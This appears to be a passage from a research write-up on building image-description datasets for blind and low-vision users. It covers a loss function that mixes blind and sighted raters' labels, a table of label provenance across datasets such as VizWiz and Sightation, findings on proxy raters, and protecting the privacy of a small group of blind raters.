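$$L = L_B^{(n)} + \lambda\left(L_S^{(N)} - L_S^{(n)}\right)$$

$L_B^{(n)}$ is the loss on blind people's labels for the shared sample. The other two terms are losses on sighted people's labels, one for the remaining items and one for the shared sample. This would work for a simple Bradley-Terry model that scores descriptions with a weighted sum of features such as length and amount of commentary, because that is a form of logistic regression. A developer could use it to learn how much blind users care about each feature. The guarantees don't extend to training a whole VLM.

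### What a dataset should disclose

These methods work only if the dataset records where each label came from. Kang and colleagues' comparison of datasets has a column for whether blind and low-vision people validated each one, which is a useful start but doesn't show what they validated. The comparison lists the original VizWiz questions and answers as validated, although no blind people judged those answers for the dataset. A fuller record would include who gave each label, what they could perceive, and on whose behalf they judged.

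| Labels | Who rated | What they could perceive | On whose behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz short answers | US crowd workers | Photo and typed question | Most other people |
| Sightation preferences | 30 sighted people | Diagram and descriptions | Themselves |
| Sightation usefulness ratings | Eight blind or low-vision teachers | Descriptions only | Readers doing classroom tasks |
| VL-Guide scores | 25 sighted people | Photo, request and answer | Blind users, through a scoring guide |

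The last column is the easiest to get wrong. Dagne, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *Informal carers’ perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies*, distinguish between asking a carer how much pain a patient is in and asking how much pain the patient would report. Findings conflict on which question gets closer to patients' own answers. Of 55 people caring for someone with multiple sclerosis, 35% thought their own view was more useful to doctors and 24% preferred to answer as the patient would. For pain in dementia, more carers preferred to answer as the patient would, though only 29 responded. Dagne and colleagues add that there is no evidence on whether proxies follow the instruction they get. A dataset should therefore include the exact wording of the question, and its makers should ask some raters afterwards whose opinion they gave.

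The record for each blind rater should include whether they have any useful sight, when they lost their sight, and whether they heard a description of the image or a list of errors before rating. Because there are only eight teachers, publishing all of this alongside their ages and schools could identify them, so broad categories are safer. The dataset should keep each person's labels separate under an anonymous code and include a random sample that both groups rated. Later users can then measure how well blind raters agree with one another and calculate $r$ for the question they care about.
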